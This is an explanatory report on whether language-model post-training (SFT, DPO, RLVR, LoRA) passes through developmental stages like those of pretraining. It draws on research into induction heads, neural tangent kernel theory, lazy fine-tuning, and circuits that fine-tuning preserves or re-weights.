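# Whether Post-Training Passes Through Developmental Stages Like Those of Pretraining

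## Stages in pretraining and the steps of post-training

A large language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers train the model in two parts. Pretraining, the first and longest run, starts from random weights (the numbers that set the strength of the network's internal connections) and adjusts them over a very large body of text to produce a base model. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoner.

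Researchers who compare copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining find that certain internal structures appear in a recognisable order, some within a short window, and that new behaviour appears along with them. They know much less about whether post-training has similar stages. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, gives one practical reason to care. If a capability can appear after only a little more training, tests on an intermediate copy are weak evidence about the finished model.

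### How developers train a language model

All the procedures below work by gradient descent. A loss function measures how badly the model did on some examples, and each update shifts every trainable weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The procedures differ in what the loss rewards.

In pretraining, the objective is to give high probability to the token that actually comes next in each passage of the corpus.

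Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps this next-token objective but applies it to example answers, so the model learns to imitate them. When the examples are instructions with responses, SFT is also called instruction tuning.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Its objective is to make the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one, relative to a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from the start of DPO.

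Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses no example answers. The model writes its own, and an automatic check marks each one, for example by whether the final number matches or the program passes its tests. The objective is to raise the average reward. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization. As *WildTrace* (2026) describes it, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer's reward counts only relative to the others in its group. So if every answer to a question fails, or every answer passes, their rewards contribute nothing to the update.

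Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of parameters trained during fine-tuning. It works with any of the objectives above and adds none of its own. The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and training adjusts only an addition BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an addition of rank 16, this means training about 131,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million.

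A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Almost all claims about how a model develops rely on comparing checkpoints. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models train, said in Quanta Magazine's interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that companies rarely share intermediate checkpoints of proprietary models, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer. Saphra also argues that small accidents early in a run can permanently affect a model, so a single run may be misleading.

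### Two meanings of "stage"

Engineers and interpretability researchers mean different things by "stages" of training. For engineers, a stage is a scheduled training run, and developers change the data and the objective before starting the next one. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, uses the word this way when it calls reinforcement learning the "third stage of post-training". *OLMo-Detect* (2026) similarly lists SFT, DPO and RLVR as three sequential "phases". Developers can choose different steps. The open recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, omits DPO and runs reinforcement learning against a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. "Pipeline step" is a clearer name for these stages and phases.

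A developmental stage is a period within one training run when the model forms a particular internal structure and the behaviour that goes with it, while the training objective stays the same. Developers don't schedule these stages and may not notice that one has happened.

The open question is whether a model goes through developmental stages within a single SFT or RLVR run, while the training recipe stays fixed. A model also behaves differently after SFT than before it, and differently again after RLVR, but that is expected because developers trained it on different things in each step. Treating those differences as evidence of developmental stages would confuse the two senses of "stage".

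### What stages look like in pretraining

The best-studied case is the formation of induction heads. Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers in which components called attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B.

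This takes two heads in different layers. A previous-token head, in the earlier layer, copies some information about each token into the next position. The induction head then finds a position whose preceding token matches the current one, attends to it, and copies that position's token. The rule works for any A and B, even in sequences of random tokens, so it can't be a memorised table of phrases.

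Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In-context learning, the ability to predict better by drawing on earlier text, improved sharply in the same window. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the loss at the 50th token of a passage minus the loss at the 500th. This difference was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) before the window and about 0.4 after it, and it hardly changed for the rest of training. The ordinary loss curve showed only a small bump during the window.

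The change is much clearer in individual tokens. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the model became far better at completing "Dursleys", a name that recurs there. But it also began to make a new error at the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", where it predicted "Dursley" because that name had followed "Mrs" both times before. This error is good evidence about the mechanism, since a general improvement in prediction would be unlikely to produce it.

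Changes that occur together could have a common cause, so the researchers also altered the architecture to let each head blend the previous token's information into the current position, which removes the need for a separate previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models, which otherwise never show the jump, acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual. In small models, deleting the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. The evidence for large models was weaker because it was mostly correlational and some of those runs had only about 15 checkpoints.

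Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, asked what comes before and after that window. They trained two very small transformers, one on text and one on a synthetic regression problem. They divided each run into stages using the local learning coefficient, a measure of the complexity of the model's current solution, and then looked for matching changes in structure and behaviour.

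The text model had two layers of attention heads and about 3 million parameters. In the first 900 steps it learned bigram statistics, which predict the next token from the current token alone, and its loss came within 0.3 nats of the theoretical minimum for that strategy. Between steps 900 and 6,500 it began to use its positional embedding, which encodes each token's position in the passage. Until then, deleting the embedding had made almost no difference. Over the same steps, the model got better at predicting common sequences of three and four tokens. Previous-token heads began to form between steps 6,500 and 8,500. Induction heads completed the circuit between steps 8,500 and 17,000, and the model then began to learn from context. Hoogland and colleagues found no notable changes after that.

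The order makes sense as a progression from simple strategies to more complex ones, and it also appears in training on artificial data. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on artificial sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. Their models first gave every symbol equal probability, then used the frequencies of single symbols in the context, and then moved rapidly to the correct bigram solution. They also found evidence that the intermediate solution delayed the final one, so an early strategy may hinder a later one as well as lead to it.

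The second model of Hoogland and colleagues, with about 50,000 parameters, was trained on lists of number pairs in which y was a noisy linear function of x. The function changed with every list, so the model had to infer it from the pairs. In the first 1,000 steps, the model learned to ignore the pairs and predict roughly zero, the best guess without context. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to use them. Over two further stages, ending at step 320,000, its performance kept improving on typical lists but got worse on lists with unusually large inputs, and many weights in the network's final normalisation layer shrank to zero. A stage can evidently simplify the model, with some loss of generality, and need not add anything to it.

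Most of these stages would have been hard to identify from the loss curve. In the regression model, the curve clearly shows two of the four boundaries, at 1,000 and 40,000 steps. In the text model, the boundaries are harder to see. Barez and colleagues explain that a smooth curve can hide sudden changes because total loss is an average over many abilities. If the model acquires each ability at a different time, the individual drops are not visible in the average.

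Two toy models are too few to establish a general pattern, and Hoogland and colleagues say that other architectures or data may develop differently. Induction heads, at least, do form early in much larger models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined ten checkpoints from each of three models with about a billion active parameters, and found that two-thirds of the heads in the final induction circuit were already identifiable within the first 0.3 to 2 per cent of training. However, many other early induction heads later lost that role, and only about a third of the heads that belonged to either the early or the final circuit belonged to both. The models kept the ability even as the heads implementing it changed, which counts against the view that a stage completes a structure and later training leaves it unchanged.

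### Four working tests for a stage

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a developmental stage. The four tests below are this report's own working standard for comparing post-training with pretraining.

1. Something inside the model changes within a bounded interval of training.
2. A change in behaviour that the internal change could explain comes with it or soon after it.
3. The change recurs when researchers repeat the run with other random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data.
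4. No change in the data, the objective or the learning rate explains it.

Induction heads pass all four tests. They form during a narrow window of training, and in-context learning jumps within that window. Hoogland and colleagues repeated their text training run with five seeds and found the first four stages every time, although the late part of training split into further stages in three of the five runs. Olsson and colleagues checked that no scheduled change in learning rate or weight decay coincided with the window in which induction heads form.

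The evidence for the other stages is weaker. In the text model's bigram stage, behaviour and overall complexity change, but nobody has identified the component responsible. The final part of both models' training fails the second test because no matching behaviour was found.

The first test requires a continuous measure. Exact-match accuracy counts only answers that are entirely right, so it can jump even when the probability of the right answer rises smoothly. Critics have traced some reports of sudden abilities to this artefact. Barez and colleagues accept that it explains some of the reports, but they also cite sharp changes in continuous measures and in internal representations.

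The second test has to allow for a delay. In Hoogland and colleagues' text model, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to work together during the stage before either kind of head had formed, and before outputs measurably changed. Saphra described a similar lag in masked language models, which fill in blanks instead of predicting the next token. An internal structure developed first, and immediately afterwards the models got much better at certain difficult points of grammar. How long a delay to allow is a judgement, but a longer delay weakens the link.

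A stage recurs if the same events happen in the same order across runs, even if they happen at different step numbers. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the timing depends heavily on how much text each update contains. With B sequences of C tokens per update, induction heads form after about N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38 tokens, where T is a constant of roughly 570,000. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million tokens. The formula fitted models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Two runs with different batch sizes can therefore go through the same stages at different points in training.

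The fourth test causes the most trouble in post-training. Each move from one pipeline step to the next changes both the data and the objective, so a sudden change in the model at that point is not evidence of a developmental stage. RLVR adds a subtler difficulty. The model trains on answers it has just written, so its training data shift as it changes, even if the developers change nothing. The test is best read as excluding changes that developers impose and allowing those that result from the model's own learning. Under that reading, however, a stage in RLVR is harder to interpret than one in pretraining, where the text does not depend on the model.

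Passing all four would still not prove that the structure causes the behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, sets out a more demanding procedure for studying abrupt learning: identify the visible event, track hidden quantities such as attention patterns, build a reduced mathematical model of them, and test that model by intervention. Few studies of any kind of training complete all these steps. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to change the conditions under which a structure forms, which remains unusual. Most experiments only delete the structure after it has formed.

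### The dispute over "phase transition"

Many researchers call such events phase transitions, though others object to the name. Olsson and colleagues use "phase change" and tentatively suggest an analogy to melting ice. Aoyama and colleagues use "emergence", "phase change" and "phase transition" interchangeably. Barez and colleagues use "phase transition" for any qualitative shift in behaviour or representation and say they do not assume the shift is discontinuous.

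The objection is that most of the evidence consists of S-shaped curves, which are flat, then steep, then flat again, and that such curves have more ordinary explanations. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, whose product should be 1, and a loss of ½(1 − ab)². Gradient descent moves a at the rate b(1 − ab) and b at the rate a(1 − ab). When both are small, each has almost no gradient, because the gradient on one is proportional to the other. If they start out equal, their product p obeys the logistic equation, dp/dt = 2p(1 − p), whose solution is S-shaped. The curve steepens even though nothing about the problem changes. An attention head likewise depends on several weight matrices that are of little use until all of them are roughly right, so one would expect it to improve slowly at first and then rapidly.

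In statistical physics, a phase transition occurs when the most stable state of a system with very many parts switches as temperature, or some other control parameter, passes a critical value. A single training run has no obvious counterpart to that. A looser usage, from the study of dynamical systems, requires only that the weights move from near one point where the gradient vanishes to another. The two-weight example fits the looser usage, since both gradients vanish at a = b = 0, but falls well short of the physicists' definition. Hoogland and colleagues start from a theory of Bayesian learning that has transitions in something close to the strict sense as the amount of data grows, but they concede that the general connection to stagewise development in deep learning "remains to be understood".

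Two results are reasons not to read much into a steep curve. *A ghost mechanism* (2025), which studies a simplified model of recurrent networks, includes a run in which the loss falls abruptly around epoch 1,500 without the bifurcation (a qualitative change in the system's dynamics) that the drop might suggest. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied how induction heads form in a controlled setting. Barez and colleagues summarise the result as many heads developing gradually, with contributions that largely add up to a sharp overall change.

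How sudden a change appears also depends on how often the model is measured. Xu tracked attention sinks, heads that put most of their attention on the first token whatever the text contains. In one model their share of all heads rose from 7 to 70 per cent between neighbouring checkpoints, but those checkpoints are about 147 billion tokens apart, so the change may not have been sudden. In the other two models the share rose gradually.

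The term "phase transition" leads readers to expect abrupt changes in post-training. Someone looking for one during SFT might dismiss a structure that forms steadily over a third of the run, even if it passes all four tests. "Stage" is the safer term because it requires a bounded interval but allows the change to be gradual or abrupt.

### Three views of post-training

The first view is that fine-tuning is a nearly linear adjustment, in which the weights move so little that the model behaves like a first-order expansion around its starting point and keeps the internal features it learned in pretraining. The second view is that post-training re-weights existing mechanisms, changing how strongly or on which inputs the model uses them, without forming new ones. The third view is that post-training has its own developmental stages and can build mechanisms the base model lacked.

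## The view that fine-tuning is a near-linear adjustment

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) asked why a model with 100 million or more parameters can learn a task from a couple of dozen examples without memorising them. On the near-linear view, it can do so because pretraining has already supplied the features the task needs, and fine-tuning only adjusts how the output depends on them. If so, post-training is mathematically much simpler than pretraining and cannot have developmental stages.

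### The expansion and its kernel

Let f(x; θ) be one output of the network, such as the score of a particular next token, for input x and weights θ. Let θ₀ be the pretrained weights. The first-order expansion around them is

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩.

The gradient ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight, and the angle brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add". The expression is linear in the weights but not in x, because computing the gradient still requires the whole pretrained network. It is a linear model with one feature per weight, and every feature comes from pretraining.

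*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls training "lazy" when the model behaves like its linear expansion around its starting point. The alternative is feature learning, in which internal representations change in ways the expansion can't capture.

In the lazy regime, the effect of training on one example and testing on another depends on the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how similar their gradients are:

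K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), ∇f(x′; θ₀)⟩.

A gradient-descent step on x′ with learning rate η moves the weights by −ηχ∇f(x′; θ₀), where χ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. To first order, this step changes the output on x by −ηχK(x, x′), where K(x, x′) is the dot product of the weight gradients of f at x and x′. If these gradients are perpendicular, the output on x does not change to first order.

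Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced this kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* for networks that start from random weights. They proved that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features*, a forum post about this result, explains how the output can change while the neurons that feed it stay almost the same. If there are 10,000 of these neurons, a shift of one ten-thousandth in each can move the output by 1.

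The post presents this as a serious weakness of the theory, because a network that can't learn features would need something like a car detector in its random starting weights, which is extremely unlikely. That is a strong objection to a lazy account of pretraining, and Malladi and colleagues agree that kernel behaviour doesn't describe the pretraining of large models. The objection is much weaker against a lazy account of fine-tuning, because the network may already have a car detector when fine-tuning begins.

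### When fine-tuning should be lazy

Malladi and colleagues extended the theory to pretrained starting weights. In their definition, training shows kernel behaviour if it meets two conditions:

- **Linearization:** the change in output at each step is close to the first-order prediction, ⟨∇f(x; θₜ₋₁), θₜ − θₜ₋₁⟩.
- **Fixed features:** the gradient stays close to its value before fine-tuning, so ∇f(x; θₜ) ≈ ∇f(x; θ₀).

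The fixed-features condition matters more than the linearization condition for the question of stages. Linearization concerns only the change from one step to the next, and any smooth network satisfies it if the learning rate is small enough, even while the network is forming induction heads. The fixed-features condition requires the features at every step to stay close to those at the start, which rules out new structure.

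Their theorem applies to what they call natural tasks, where the output derivative χ before any fine-tuning goes to zero on every example as the pretrained model gets wider. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative for the correct word's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that word, so at p = 0.99 it is only −0.01. An infinitely wide pretrained model would therefore already give the correct word a probability of 1 on every example of a natural task.

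Whether a task is natural depends on the prompt. To classify film reviews, developers can attach a new output layer with random weights, but that layer starts with no information about the task, so χ stays large however wide the model is. Alternatively, they can add "It was" and a blank to the review, then compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" as the missing word. This turns classification into the fill-in-the-blank problem used in pretraining. A poor prompt loses this advantage. In one question-classification task, the prompt was just a colon, and Malladi and colleagues suggest that this gave the model too little information.

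The theorem states that prompt-based fine-tuning on a natural task meets both conditions in the infinite-width limit. It also requires that the network's outputs stay bounded as width grows and that training can still change them. Malladi and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with a three-layer linear network, f(x) = VWUx, in which V stays frozen. If a step changes W by ΔW and U by ΔU, the output changes by

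V·ΔW·U·x + V·W·ΔU·x + V·ΔW·ΔU·x.

The expansion predicts the first two terms but omits the third, which comes from the two layers changing together. Each weight change is proportional to χ, so the predicted terms scale with χ and the interaction scales with χ². In pretraining, χ is of order 1, so the interaction is comparable in size to the other terms. On a natural task, χ shrinks towards zero and the interaction becomes negligible. The output then changes only slightly, so χ stays small and the interaction remains negligible at the next step.

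Whether fine-tuning is near-linear matters to the question of stages. An induction circuit needs heads in two layers that are useful only in combination, and a model trained in the near-linear, or "lazy", regime has almost no way to develop such a combination from scratch.

### Adam and LoRA

The derivation so far uses plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's update using running averages of past gradients. Every update therefore depends on the whole history of the run. Early in training, with a small learning rate, those averages stay close to the current gradient. Adam then approximately moves every weight by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. A gradient of (0.001, −2) becomes (1, −1). For this sign-based method, Malladi and colleagues derived the kernel

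K_sign(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), sign(∇f(x′; θ₀))⟩.

A step on x′ changes the output on x by −η sign(χ) K_sign(x, x′). The kernel is not symmetric, so training on x′ may affect x more than training on x affects x′. The change also doesn't depend on the size of the error, so a nearly correct example has as much influence as a badly wrong one. The approximation covers only early training. Malladi and colleagues cite concurrent work by Littwin and Yang, who found that no kernel can describe Adam in general when batches are large.

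LoRA changes the kernel less than one might expect. Suppose a layer computes Wh from its input h, and let g be the gradient of the network's output with respect to Wh. For two examples, fully fine-tuning the layer contributes ⟨g, g′⟩⟨h, h′⟩ to the kernel. LoRA adds BA to W, with B starting at zero and A at random values. While B is zero, changing A has no effect, so only B has a gradient and the contribution is ⟨g, g′⟩⟨Ah, Ah′⟩.

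The only difference is that A randomly projects the layer's inputs onto k dimensions, where k is the rank of the addition. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such a projection roughly preserves inner products if k is large enough, and the required k grows only logarithmically with the number of examples. So if full fine-tuning is lazy, LoRA should learn much the same things in much the same order. But the guarantee is loose. With 32 examples and an allowed error of half the largest possible kernel entry, the published bound reaches 95 per cent confidence only at ranks above about 360. In Malladi and colleagues' experiments, LoRA at rank 8 performed similarly to full fine-tuning on several tasks.

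### What a fixed kernel implies for stages

Take a set of training examples and let r be the list of errors, prediction minus target. The loss is half the sum of their squares. With small steps, the rule for a single update gives

dr/dt = −ηKr,

where t counts steps and K is the matrix of kernel values between training examples. An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors across the examples that K only rescales, by a factor λ, its eigenvalue. If c is the amount of error along that eigenvector, then dc/dt = −ηλc, and so

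c(t) = c(0) exp(−ηλt).

Suppose there are two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01. The learning rate is 0.01, and the error along each starts at 1.

| Steps | Error where λ = 1 | Error where λ = 0.01 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 5,000 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| 50,000 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

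The model learns one pattern within a few hundred steps and the other over tens of thousands. A researcher with checkpoints only at steps 0, 500 and 50,000 could easily mistake this for two stages. But the model learns both patterns from the start. Its error on the slower pattern falls fastest at step 0 and would follow exactly the same curve if the faster pattern didn't exist. In the artificial-sequence experiments of Edelman and colleagues, by contrast, an early solution seemed to delay a later one.

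The eigenvalues of real kernels can have a much wider spread. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) computed kernels for LoRA on RoBERTa, a masked language model with 125 million parameters. After they added a small constant to every eigenvalue, the ratio of the largest to the smallest ranged from about 10 to about 11,600, depending on the task and the layers trained. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) notes that the smallest eigenvalue sets the overall speed of convergence. A lazy run could therefore end with some patterns barely learned.

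A fixed kernel also rules out a loss curve that stays flat and then drops. With squared loss, the curve is a sum of decaying exponentials, so it is always steepest at the start. Cross-entropy loss is also steepest at the start, because fixing the kernel makes training convex (*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, 2024), and a convex loss never falls faster as training continues if the gradient steps are small. The plateau in the earlier two-weight example depends on a kernel, a² + b², that starts near zero and grows. Exact-match accuracy could still jump in a lazy run, though.

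The claim that no feature forms also depends on what counts as a feature. In the comments on the forum post, a reader objected that a feature may be a combination of many neurons, and that some combinations could change even if single neurons don't. The post's author agreed that a few do, including the one that drives the output, but replied that the kernel, which determines what the model learns next, stays fixed. A researcher who tracks directions in a model's activations might therefore detect a change even in a lazy run.

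The case against stages then has five premises:

1. A wide pretrained model already nearly solves the fine-tuning task when the prompt is suitable.
2. If it does, fine-tuning meets the linearization and fixed-features conditions.
3. Under those conditions, training is regression with a kernel inherited from pretraining.
4. With a fixed kernel and a convex loss, no feature forms and no plateau comes before a sudden drop.
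5. A developmental stage requires an internal structure to form.

The first premise is empirical. The second is a theorem for infinitely wide networks, but whether it holds approximately for real models is also an empirical question. The third and fourth are mathematical, and the fifth is part of this report's definition of a stage.

The evidence for the first premise is weak. If it holds, the average output derivative should shrink with width, so Malladi and colleagues compared RoBERTa models 768 and 1,024 units wide. The derivative was smaller in the wider model on four of nine tasks, the same on two and larger on three. In the wider model it ranged from 0.25 to 0.52, far from zero. The wider model is also deeper, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width. Direct measurements of the two conditions were also mixed, showing kernel behaviour in 8 of 14 tasks.

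The infinite-width limit also departs from practice because it holds the number of training steps constant as width grows, whereas developers choose a model of a certain size and may then train it for thousands of steps. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues give a bound on how far the weights can move, and this bound grows in proportion to both the initial error and the length of training. If developers add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, the bound levels off. They can therefore encourage lazy training without infinite width, and in the paper's experiments a moderate penalty reduced accuracy only slightly. The proofs assume squared loss and gradient descent, but the experiments used cross-entropy and a variant of Adam.

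### Reinforcement learning on long reasoning

It is doubtful that RLVR on long reasoning problems is close enough to a natural task for the theorem to apply. The model learns only from questions it sometimes gets wrong, so if it already answered every question correctly almost every time, it would have almost nothing to learn from. A defender of the near-linear view could reply that the model writes its own answers, so it already gives many of their tokens a high probability. The output derivative is small at those tokens and large only where the model was unsure. Nobody has shown that this is enough to meet the theorem's conditions.

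Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, prove that in the lazy regime the updates of group relative policy optimization point in a nearly constant direction, set by the average gradient of successful answers at the start of training. They assume this regime, citing Malladi and colleagues, who tested models on filling in a single blank after training on a few dozen to a few hundred examples. The assumption is harder to justify for long answers, because the proof treats the probability of a whole answer as approximately linear in the weights. If training raises the log-probability of each token by just 0.001, an answer of 5,000 tokens becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as likely, whereas the linear estimate is 6 times.

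Other work applies kernels to reinforcement learning without settling whether the features stay fixed. In *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026) derive a kernel description that allows the training data to change as the agent learns. A kernel description can therefore handle changing data in principle, but they tested their method on a simple grid world.

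*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) analyses language models directly, using a kernel recomputed from the current weights at each step. This analysis can explain a loss of diversity without any new mechanism, because the model's internal representations of different inputs tend to point in similar directions, so rewarding a token in one context also favours it in others. However, Tomihari argues that effective learning depends on rapid change in the final layer, which helps determine the kernel. If so, the features do not stay fixed. Tomihari supports this argument by measuring how soon each layer approaches its end state. The final layer does so before the others, but this doesn't show how much the kernel changed.

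RLVR can plateau even with a perfectly fixed kernel, because maximizing average reward, unlike minimizing cross-entropy, is not a convex problem. Suppose a single score z determines the probability of success, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the objective is to raise p. With a constant kernel k, gradient ascent moves z at the rate ηkp(1 − p), so p rises at the rate ηkp²(1 − p)², which is about 640 times faster at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.01. Group relative policy optimization divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which reduces the ratio to about 130 but leaves the curve S-shaped. A long flat stretch followed by a rapid rise in reward is therefore compatible with lazy training, and only evidence from inside the model could show that a new mechanism had formed.

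## The view that post-training re-weights mechanisms formed in pretraining

On the re-weighting view, post-training only changes how a model uses the mechanisms it already has. This view is weaker than the near-linear view because it doesn't require the weights to move only slightly or the kernel to stay fixed.

Training can re-weight an existing mechanism without being lazy, that is, without staying close to a first-order expansion around the starting weights. Suppose a base model already computes something useful, m(x), but multiplies it by a gate of size 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), where w is a trainable weight. If training raises w from −4.6 to 4.6, the gate opens from 0.01 to 0.99, whereas the first-order expansion predicts an opening of only 0.10. The gate also opens unevenly, because a small change in w moves it 25 times as much when it is half open as at the start. Behaviour could therefore stay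 flat and then jump, much as in-context learning did when induction heads formed, even though m(x) has not changed.

If post-training suddenly brings an existing mechanism into use, the change could pass all four working tests for a stage, since the first requires only some internal change within a bounded interval. But it would not be a developmental stage, which also requires a new structure to form. Only a mechanism that the base model lacked would be evidence against the re-weighting view, so a sudden change during post-training does not by itself count against it.

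### Wrappers in small synthetic models

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied models whose abilities they knew in advance. They made some by compiling a program into transformer weights with the Tracr library. They trained others on strings from a probabilistic context-free grammar (rules that generate text by random choices) and on tasks such as counting how often a letter occurs.

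In the main experiment, they pretrained a model to count letters, mostly "a", and then fine-tuned it to count only "b". In some or all of the fine-tuning strings, "b" occurred exactly once more than "a", so the model could take a shortcut by counting "a" and adding one. They varied how many strings allowed the shortcut and how often the pretraining task had been to count "b" (0.1, 10 or 30 per cent of the time). The fine-tuning learning rate was either a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining average.

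When pretraining had almost never included b, the fine-tuned model did well only on strings where the shortcut held, and its accuracy fell sharply when it had to count a. Jain and colleagues argue that the model had kept its ability to count a and learned a "wrapper" that adds one to the result. If f is the original capability and g is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)).

They looked for the wrapper by pruning (deleting) the neurons whose removal most helped the original task. At the smaller learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored accuracy at counting *a* and lowered accuracy on the new task. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read the activations at one layer, could still recover the count of *a* from the fine-tuned model. In the compiled model, the attention heads still attended to *a* after fine-tuning on *b*. This changed only when the learning rate was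 larger and the data contained no shortcut.

Finally, they fine-tuned the models in reverse, back towards the original task. The paper's abstract says the capability returned after "only a few gradient steps", but the measured times were longer than that suggests. Models that had often counted b in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that had rarely done so, which had the clearest wrappers, took about 3,000. A comparison model that had never learned to count a needed 4,500 steps, and succeeded only with the larger learning rate. Some of the old capability evidently remained, but in the models with the clearest wrappers it reduced the number of steps by only about a third.

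In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues took small language models that write children's stories, fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Under one protocol, twists fell to 12 per cent of stories, the same rate as a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of retraining, the rates were 56 per cent for the fine-tuned model and 31 per cent for the control. After 300 steps they were 69 and 44 per cent, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up.

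The same paper contains exceptions. With the larger learning rate, probes found less of the original capability in models that had relied on the shortcut. When pretraining had included b more often, models that were still inaccurate at counting b learned to count it properly during fine-tuning, so fine-tuning could teach a skill in this setting. The wrappers appeared where the experimenters had designed the task so that a wrapper was enough. This is good evidence that models take an easy route when they have one, but little evidence about tasks with no such route.

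### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it keep track of objects in boxes. A prompt places seven objects in seven labelled boxes, then asks what one of the boxes contains. Oddly, fine-tuning on arithmetic makes the model much better at this.

They first looked in the base model for the circuit, the set of components that performs the task. They used path patching, which runs the model on the real prompt and on a scrambled one with different objects, labels and question. It then replaces the signal along a single path between components with the signal from the scrambled run. If the right answer becomes much less likely, the path matters. Working backwards from the output, they found 90 heads in four groups, then removed those that contributed less than 1 per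 cent, leaving 72.

Structure Reader heads gather information about the sentence that mentions the queried box. Position Detector heads use this information to find the correct object's position in the prompt, and Position Transmitter heads carry that position to the last token. There, Value Fetcher heads use the position to attend to the object and copy its name. The model therefore passes along the object's position rather than the box label or the object itself.

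Prakash and colleagues then ran the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model, with the output of every other head fixed at its average.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of the 72 heads | Share of full accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 89% |
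| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random circuits of the same size scored at most 1 per cent, so the original circuit survives fine-tuning. But it explains less of the improvement than the last column suggests, because most of the accuracy it recovers was there before fine-tuning. Vicuna barely improved on Llama. Goat gained 16 percentage points over Llama, and the original 72 heads account for 7 of those points. When the researchers searched Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original one. They report that the extra heads perform the same functions.

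To find the source of the gain, Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of each group of heads from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B while both processed the same prompt. Copying the Value Fetcher outputs alone raised Llama-7B to the full accuracy of the fine-tuned models, and copying the Position Transmitter outputs also helped considerably. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning improved the model's use of positional information to fetch the right object. However, the Value Fetchers come last in the circuit, so their outputs also reflect any improvements earlier in the circuit. The copied heads also came from the larger circuits, so the experiment can't separate the effect of improved original heads from that of added heads, though the researchers suspect that both contribute.

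Others have read these results the opposite way. *TuCo* (2025), which proposes a measure of how much fine-tuning contributes to a response, cites both Jain and colleagues and Prakash and colleagues for the idea that fine-tuning creates additional circuits. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a mechanism. If a mechanism is any set of components that carries out an identifiable computation, then the neurons that add one to the count of *a* are a new mechanism, though a tiny one. The hundred or so extra heads in Goat are a larger addition, but they repeat a computation the model already performed.

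### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a behavioural version of the re-weighting view in *LIMA*. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that what a model knows and can do is "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small set of good examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

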